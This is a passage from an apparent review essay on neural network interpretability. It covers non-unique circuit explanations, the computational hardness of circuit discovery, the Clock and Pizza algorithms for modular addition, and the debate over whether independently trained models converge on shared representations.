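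Pierucci and colleagues accept that the question is empirical. They expect considerable overlap between a language model's distinctions and human ones, because the model learns mostly from human writing. Their argument, which rests only on the number of possibilities, rules out a guarantee that every distinction has a convenient description. This limit applies to anything that uses finite descriptions, including a superhuman machine. It also applies to the possible states of a pocket calculator, even though engineers understand calculators completely.

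### Several right answers

Researchers who do find a readable explanation face a different problem, because other explanations may fit equally well. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network that makes this easy to see. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

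The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and the output always equals x₂.

One explanation is that v₁ copies x₂ and the other components cancel out. Another is that v₂ and v₄ together produce the answer, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, while v₁, v₃ and v₅ cancel out. Both explanations are correct for every input. The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} each give the right output on their own, and neither contains an unnecessary component. The toy network has five such circuits in all.

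The smallest circuit, {v₁}, is an appealing choice, but a researcher can easily miss it. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} seems minimal if the researcher removes one component at a time, because each removal spoils the output, yet removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm. Removing any group of components from {v₂, v₄} spoils the output, even though {v₁} is a smaller circuit elsewhere in the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that seemed to track human emotions, because they had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The essay reports a similar result in BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones, so the network had learned nothing. For 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the activations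 correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance.

A standard statistical correction removes the chance correlations, and comparing a trained network with a randomised one exposes many of the other false discoveries. But neither remedy helps when several explanations really do fit. To make this problem precise, the essay defines an explanatory task by three choices: the questions that an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error D. The overall error of an explanation e is then

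L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer from e)

The task is *identifiable* if a single explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences that the researcher has decided do not matter.

In the toy network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} explain the output equally well. A researcher can test them further by intervening on individual components. Forcing v₁ to 0 makes the output 0 for every input, but the circuit {v₂, v₄}, which leaves out v₁, predicts no change. Forcing v₂ to 0 changes the output to x₁ ⊕ x₂, but {v₁} predicts no change. After enough of these tests, both small circuits are ruled out, and the best explanation is the full list of six components, which is unique but longer.

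As the toy network illustrates, whether researchers can single out an explanation depends on their questions as well as on the network. When a network has several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions. When many different classifiers fit the same activations, it recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for instance to simple ones. That restriction can still leave more than one explanation. The essay cites exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible circuits, all of them accurate and minimal.

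This limit applies to any explainer who asks the same questions, human or not. It undermines the claim to have found *the* algorithm of a network, but it is poor evidence for alien structure, since the competing explanations may all be easy to understand. It also affects claims of universality, because two teams that report different circuits in two networks may have picked different explanations from the same set of possibilities.

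### The cost of finding a circuit

Even a short, unique explanation could be hard to find. A network with 100 components has 2^100 possible circuits, and a computer that checked a billion of them each second would need about 40 trillion years. Many search problems have methods that avoid checking every option, and this one might too. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines when such methods can exist for multi-layer perceptrons, a simple and common type of neural network.

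They proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard. If the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Many of these versions remain hard even for networks with few layers, and accepting an approximate answer does not generally make them easier.

These are worst-case results. They show that no efficient method works on every network, but not that training produces networks on which such methods fail. They also depend on what the researcher wants to find. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is one that works but would stop working if at least one particular component were removed. The method puts the network's components in order, removes half of them and checks whether the rest still works. Because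 the whole network works and an empty circuit does not, the method can keep halving the range between a working circuit and a failing one until they differ by a single component. For 1,000 components this takes about ten checks. However, the resulting circuit may still contain many useless parts.

Hadad and colleagues show that harder versions can be manageable in practice, at least for small image classifiers. They wanted circuits that stay faithful to the network for every slightly altered version of an image, not only for the versions tested. To check a circuit, they joined it to a copy of the full network, gave both the same input and used a program called a verifier to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set amount.

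On a network that reads handwritten digits, ordinary testing found a circuit in about 0.3 seconds. These circuits averaged 12.6 neurons, and only 19% of them stayed faithful under all the small alterations. The method with proofs took about ten minutes per circuit, roughly 2,000 times as long, but all of its circuits stayed faithful and they averaged only 15.8 neurons. On a network that classifies small colour photographs, the proofs raised the time per circuit from 0.2 seconds to about 50 minutes.

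Hadad and colleagues also searched for the smallest possible circuits by looking for *blocking sets*, groups of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, the smallest collection with at least one member from every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding this collection is NP-complete, but existing programs often do it quickly. In some runs, they could prove that no smaller faithful circuit existed. Verifiers cannot yet handle the largest models, so nobody knows how well the method would work on them.

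An artificial researcher would face the same worst cases as a human one, though it could check far more circuits in the same time. How hard a circuit is to find also has little to do with how hard it is to understand. A circuit of three components might take a century to find but only a minute to explain. A quick search can also return a circuit whose function nobody understands, because a circuit is only a list of parts and connections.

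### Computation without a shortcut

Stephen Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* gives a reason to think that many networks have no short explanation. A process is *computationally irreducible* if the only general way to learn what it will do is to run it step by step. Astronomers, by contrast, can predict an eclipse in 2100 without simulating every day until then. Wolfram has spent decades studying simple programs that seem to allow no such shortcut, and he believes machine learning makes use of them.

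Wolfram supports this with experiments on grids of black and white cells. Each new row depends on the row above, and each position follows one of two simple rules. One experiment aimed for a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. A program changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept each change unless it made the result worse. It found solutions easily, and they differed from run to run. Most had no mechanism that he could recognise. A person could build a simple solution by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but the random process usually did not find it.

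Wolfram compares a trained system to a wall built from stones that happened to be lying around, fitted together without being cut to a plan. There is no deeper reason for the wall's pattern. Wolfram concludes that people should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a machine-learning system does, and that forcing such systems to be understandable would take away much of their power.

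The experiments show that a search by trial and error can miss a simple solution and settle on a messy one. Wolfram expects the messy solution to be irreducible but does not prove it, and it may have a mechanism that no one has recognised. The task may also matter, because searching for a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps does not favour general solutions, whereas a network that has to handle new sentences benefits from regularities that many sentences share.

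Wolfram describes a large exception to irreducibility, which is that every irreducible process contains "pockets of reducibility", aspects that allow shortcuts. For example, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram suggests that brains work by exploiting such pockets and that human concepts correspond to some of them. He estimates that a human language has about 30,000 common words, while a neural network may form millions of clusters of activations that could count as concepts, most of them unnamed. He is unsure whether these would be useful outside that network. He also thinks it plausible that people could use the general ideas of computation to discuss minds larger than their own.

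Computational irreducibility limits any predictor, because even a faster computer has to carry out the steps of the computation. The pockets of reducibility that people notice depend partly on what they can measure and what they care about. A network could therefore rely on regularities that have short descriptions but that nobody has had a reason to name. In that case, people would lack the vocabulary for these regularities rather than the ability to understand them.

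Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues on different grounds for a stronger conclusion, that a complete explanation of a language model is impossible. He reasons that people could write a complete explanation as a set of readable rules, which would be an expert system, the kind of hand-written rule program that researchers built in the 1980s. Expert systems, however, are much weaker than language models. But as with Sutton's history of AI research, the weakness of hand-written rules does not settle what readable rules researchers could extract from a trained network.

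Cheng also cites the Complexity Gap Theorem, which states that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. The core idea is easy to prove if simplicity is measured by the length of a computer program. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a model's behaviour has a billion bits. A million-bit explanation that was right about every input would itself be a shorter program, contradicting that assumption. This limit applies to every explainer, but it only rules out much simpler explanations that are right about every input. Freeborn's one-line formula for a landscape is slightly wrong about the many-faceted network that approximates it, but is still the best way to understand what the network does.

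The limit most clearly specific to humans comes from psychology. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only systems with a handful of interacting parts. An explanation with thousands of parts could be correct and still give nobody any insight. People often get around this by finding a quantity that summarises many parts, such as a coin's bias of 0.7, which is easy to remember when 500 individual flips are not.

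## Small networks whose algorithms have been worked out

Researchers have found short, nearly complete explanations of a few small networks. The best-known example is a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it keeps the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how it does this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, combine ordinary layers of neurons with attention layers, which move information between parts of the input.

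### Addition on a clock face

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the answer to every training pair but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

The network learned a method that resembles reading a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210 degrees. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

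The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. To add two angles in this form, it uses two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between one number and the next. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. For 8 + 7 on the clock, the answer 3 scores 1, while 4 scores 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

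On a dial with 113 positions, the correct answer's neighbours would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five dials with different step sizes, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all five. On the first dial, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the previous one. On the other four, the step is 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. An answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998 on the first dial, because eight steps of 14/113 come to almost a full turn, but −0.99 on the second.

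A pattern like this could be a by-product that the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the network. When they replaced its final scores with those from the five-cosine formula, its average penalty on test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Simple wave formulas closely matched 433 of its 512 neurons, and substituting the formulas for those neurons raised the penalty by only 3%. When they removed all the parts of the neurons' output that should matter if the explanation is right, the penalty rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer an equal chance.

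The explanation also let researchers see that the circuit for the five dials began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network's accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Accuracy rose suddenly as training removed the memorised answers.

This result can be cited for either reading. Nobody taught the network trigonometry, but training produced a method built from mathematics that people already had, as the convergence reading would predict. The method also fits the alien reading, because hardly anyone adds whole numbers by rotating points around five circles. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay urging the United States to keep training mathematicians, points out that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier structure (patterns built from waves). Without that mathematics, they would have seen the activity of hundreds of neurons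 rise and fall for no apparent reason.

Park's point shows that understanding a network can depend on specialist knowledge. But that knowledge already existed in this case, so the network does not show whether people could develop the concepts needed to understand a mechanism that used mathematics nobody had yet invented.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some of them used a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues had described. They called the earlier method the Clock algorithm and the new one the Pizza algorithm.

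The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between two numbers on the dial instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 7 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies at 225 degrees. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies opposite, at 45 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas around these lines look like slices of pizza.

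The method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Networks make up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 33% of its answers right, and with three circles it got 91%. The weakness also appears in the formula for the scores:

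Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as a and b move further apart on the dial. For single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

The Clock algorithm has to multiply the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as it increased. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

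Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. Some of the others placed the numbers along lines or twisting curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these networks for later work.

### Rearranging five cards

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of reversible operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as some single operation in the set. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards are another example. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to find the single operation c that has the same effect as two given operations, a and b, done in sequence.

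They proposed an algorithm that works for every finite group. It represents each operation x by a matrix ρ(x), a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. It then scores each possible answer:

score(c) = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. The score is highest when c matches the combined effect of a and b. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock formula.

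Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in networks of two architectures trained on seven groups. However, a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks that differed only in their random starting weights often used different sets or a different number of sets. They did not always use the simplest set. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits. The researchers still hoped that real tasks might have a "periodic table" of features that different networks draw from.

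In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with rearrangements of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. In their account, most neurons help track facts such as whether card 1 ends up in position 5. There are 25 such facts about five cards, and together they identify every rearrangement. Other neurons track whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Combining an even rearrangement with an odd one always gives an odd one, which rules out half the possible answers.

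Stander and colleagues tested their account with causal experiments, but they had to work hard to find out why the two teams disagreed. They concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about such explanations, even for a one-layer network with a well-understood task. Still, the dispute is poor evidence for alien structure, because both explanations use standard ideas from group theory.

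### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the differences between these networks are mostly superficial. They describe Clock and Pizza as versions of one algorithm that approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split a large problem into smaller ones. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

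The number 113 is prime, so the theorem cannot split it exactly. McCracken and colleagues argue that neurons do something similar by responding to numbers that are close together on a particular dial. Each dial narrows down the possible answers, and several dials together leave only one. If a network chooses m dials at random, they prove that it is enough to have

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

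Here n is the modulus, ρ is the desired probability of success, and δ is the margin by which the correct answer must beat every other answer, averaged over the dials. For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six dials are enough, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. A modulus ten times as large needs only eight. The number of dials in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

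Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that the first layer of neurons formed almost the same flat disc in both, which matched the midpoints of the Pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the supposed Clock and Pizza architectures were again nearly indistinguishable. A network that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, but the disc is a flattened version of that shape.

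This is good evidence that these networks share more than the original comparison suggested. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. A less detailed description fits more networks but predicts less about each one, such as which sums that network is most likely to get wrong.

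The explanation of this simple task also has gaps. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the simplest networks use about half as many dials as there are numbers, while networks with an added layer or a trainable representation of the inputs use only a handful. Even when networks share an algorithm, it can be easier to read in one than in another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) examined networks whose weights could take only two or three values. These networks tended to learn wave-based methods similar to those of ordinary networks, but noise made them appear harder to interpret.

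### Number patterns in language models

Language models also represent numbers with repeating patterns, even though most of their training text is not arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it stores to represent the whole numbers from 0 to 999. A Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each interval, showed spikes at intervals of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These included transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, models with other architectures such as Mamba and Kimi-Linear, and two older systems that learn only word representations.

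Fu and colleagues found the same spikes without any model, in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The spikes are therefore weaker evidence for convergence than they appear.

They therefore also tested whether the embeddings grouped numbers by their remainders. For an interval of 10, a simple classifier had to work out a number's last digit from its embedding. They corrected its accuracy for guessing:

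κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

T is the number of possible remainders, so κ is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Among models trained on the same text, a transformer reached a κ of 0.85 for the last digit, or about 87% correct, and a newer architecture, Gated DeltaNet, reached 0.78. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, had a larger spike than the transformer but did no better than guessing.

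Fu and colleagues use a simple construction to show how this can happen. Suppose a model represents each number from 0 to 999 by one value:

e(n) = 5 × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

If B is 0.03, then 7, 47 and 997 get the values 35, 35.12 and 37.97. All numbers ending in 7 stay below 40, where the numbers ending in 8 begin, so the two groups are easy to separate. If B is 31, the groups mix along the whole line, and the best linear classifier gets only about 11% right. The spike at an interval of 10 is equally large in both cases.

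When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only the numbers' overall frequencies, the spikes remained but κ fell to about 0. When they swapped in sequences of numbers from other documents, κ for the last digit fell from 0.85 to 0.29. The useful grouping therefore depends largely on how numbers relate to the words around them. It also depends on the architecture, since adding connections that let information skip layers raised the LSTM's κ from about 0 to 0.39.

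Training only on addition can also produce the same grouping. Fu and colleagues split long numbers into blocks of up to three digits, so adding them required addition modulo 1,000 within each block. Networks trained on numbers of up to nine digits developed nearly perfect groups for 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted into one block, the patterns varied with the training method and the random starting weights.

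The intervals come partly from the way people write numbers. Networks that learned addition in base 15 developed groups for 3, 5 and 15 instead, and those that learned it in base 16 developed no clear groups. Some convergence among language models may therefore reflect shared human conventions more than a structure that any intelligence would discover. This makes the patterns easier for people to understand, but weaker evidence for a universal architecture of intelligence. The results are also a reason to be cautious about similarity scores between models, because two representations can look alike without being useful in the same way.

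### What toy tasks can tell us about language and planning

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case for interpretability. Mathematicians already had an exact formula for the answer, and researchers could check their explanation on all 12,769 inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word inputs, and there is no known formula for choosing the next word. Even other kinds of modular arithmetic are harder to analyse. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) explains that some of these operations have no known algorithm to look for inside the network.

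The toy tasks show that ordinary training can produce a compact algorithm that people can read, even though nobody designed it and nothing in the training rewards legibility. But they don't show how often this happens when a network learns language, where a single sentence may depend on grammar, facts and the writer's intentions. Parts of a large model may still have short explanations, and researchers have traced how a production model adds 36 and 59.

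Some planning problems, like arithmetic, have known exact algorithms. Finding the shortest route through a maze is one, so researchers can look for those algorithms in a network trained on mazes. Planning a dinner party has no comparable algorithm, because it depends on the guests, the food and what might go wrong.

Difficulties in explaining small networks are a better guide to larger ones than successes are. If two teams can disagree about how a network with one hidden layer works, an explanation of part of a large language model needs at least as much testing. Nanda and colleagues also note that their analysis took a lot of manual work for a task with a single circuit, while larger models use many circuits.

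Small networks may also have peculiarities that large ones lack. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare simple, solvable models of learning to the hydrogen atom, which helped physicists develop ideas they could apply elsewhere. But Simon and colleagues expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. A network that adds modulo 113 may be one of those cases, so researchers have to check whether what they learned from it holds in large models.

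## Do independently trained models form the same representations?

The networks that add modulo 113 all learned one small task. The convergence reading holds more widely only if large networks with different designs and training data also learn the same features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated this claim of universality for image classifiers in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

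### Curve detectors

Their best example was the curve detector, a neuron that activates when part of an image contains a curve at a particular angle. They studied a family of these neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and together they cover every orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation started.

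A curve detector's weights make it add up the activity of simpler curve detectors from an earlier layer at each point along the curve, and subtract activity for curves that face the opposite way. Olah and colleagues tested this explanation by setting all the weights by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which have different architectures. The same four networks also contained an unexpected feature, high-low frequency detectors, which puzzled the researchers at first. These neurons respond when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

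Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of simple features recur but had not compared networks systematically. They also warned that two neurons can be active on mostly the same images and still detect different things, such as the texture of fur and the body of a dog. A proper test would check whether the same features appear in several layers of several networks, with the same pattern of weights connecting them.

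Simple features in early layers may also be the most likely to recur. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the first layers of one image network to the later layers of another, with a small trained connection in between. The hybrids classified images well, even when the two networks were trained on different collections of photographs. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

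### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues extend the claim of universality well beyond image classifiers, arguing that networks trained on different data and for different tasks, including text-only and image-only networks, are converging on one statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the networks gradually learn to model what casts them.

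"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Second, larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best solution, if there is one. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions, which should keep very large networks from learning needlessly complicated ones. These reasons suggest that the range of possible representations narrows as models improve, but several very different ones could remain.

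Huh and colleagues also show mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. In this world, each event has exactly one image and one sentence that correspond to it. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to observations a and b approaches their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

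PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose snow appears in 10% of scenes, sledges in 2% and both together in 1%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.2% of scenes. They appear together 5 times as often as that, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. Since every scene has one image and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images and text, so both networks learn the same similarities.

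Real images and sentences do not correspond one to one. No caption fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that two models that receive different information cannot form identical representations.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a set of statistics about the world is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more modestly that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations. This would be enough for structure to recur across systems, even if the networks have not found the one true description of reality.

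### Measuring similarity

The numbers inside two networks cannot be compared directly, because neuron 12 in one has no special connection to neuron 12 in the other. Researchers instead compare which items each network represents as similar. Suppose two models represent each of six words by a single number:

| | cat | dog | car | lorry | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
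| **Model B** | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of each item's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all items. The nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog" in both models, and each of the other five words also has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1, the highest possible score.

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the whole layout. For each model, researchers subtract the average position, which is 10.5 here, and then multiply the positions of every two items to get a table of similarities. If K is the table for model A and L the table for model B, then

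CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale. In this example, "cat" and "apple" get −10.5 × 9.5 = −99.75 in model A but −0.5 × 9.5 = −4.75 in model B. Over all pairs, CKA is about 0.25. The models have identical nearest neighbours, but model A puts the vehicles between the animals and the fruit, while model B puts the animals in the middle.

Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap for their main results. They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, and they argued that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. In one experiment, they compared 78 image networks and found that the networks that could do more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations.

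In another experiment, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared the ten nearest neighbours of each item. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but even the best-matched models shared an average of only 1.6 of ten, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. The researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

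### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. A wider network uses more numbers to represent each item. When this count is large relative to the number of items tested, CKA can be well above zero even for unrelated representations. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks lead to more comparisons, which raise the best score expected by chance.

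To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right images, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. A real score s then became

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s was below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.22.

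Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, CKA before calibration rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall layout or exact distances. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same overall layout would also place the same items close together.

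### Coarse and fine agreement

Two months later, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the evidence from neighbours. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may select the same neighbour because there is no better candidate. For a photograph of a car, both might select the only other car. In a much larger collection, a vision model might find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

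As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. The overlap between vision and language models remained stable when it was measured over the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

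When Koepke and colleagues used detailed descriptions of photographs, longer captions improved the agreement between language and vision models only up to 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement measured by CKA, which mostly reflects a few broad differences between items, was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models. On a measure that compares the order of all the distances between items, it was only 51% to 58%.

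Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. Language models with better scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge were no longer more similar to the vision model. This is evidence against steady convergence, but they upgraded only the language models, and the vision model may have limited how similar the two could become.

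### Relationships and distances

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the Aristotelian argument compared measures that differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The results could therefore differ because of how the measures treat distances, rather than because one is local and the other global.

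To separate these explanations, they used a global measure that ignores exact distances. A *minimum spanning tree* connects all the items with links of the shortest possible total length. In the six-word example, both trees link cat to dog, car to lorry and apple to pear. Model A's tree also links dog to car and lorry to apple, while model B's links lorry to cat and dog to apple. The trees share three of their five links, so the score is 0.6.

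On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap generally rose with model size even after calibration, just as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then required the distances to match too, giving each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the lengths of the link in the two models, after rescaling, and τ sets how much difference to tolerate. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link gets a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, but 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01. At these three settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 6%.

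A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, but their rise with model size also flattened, which is more informative. Larger models became more alike in which items they link, but showed much less sign of converging on the distances between those items.

### Is global convergence still possible?

Shi, Han and colleagues replied to all three critiques in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). They argue that the studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strictness, and that the calibration method can itself remove a trend.

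The problem comes from calibrating the best score over all layers. For shuffled data, the average CKA of two layers depends on how many dimensions each layer effectively uses. A single layer that uses many dimensions can raise the threshold for the whole model, even if the best match with the other model is in a different layer. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, so its calibrated score is 0.22. A larger model has a raw score of 0.40, but one of its layers raises the threshold to 0.30. Its calibrated score is 0.14, so it appears less similar than the small model.

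Shi and colleagues found this effect in real models. They measured how consistently CKA with vision models rose with size in four families of language models, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

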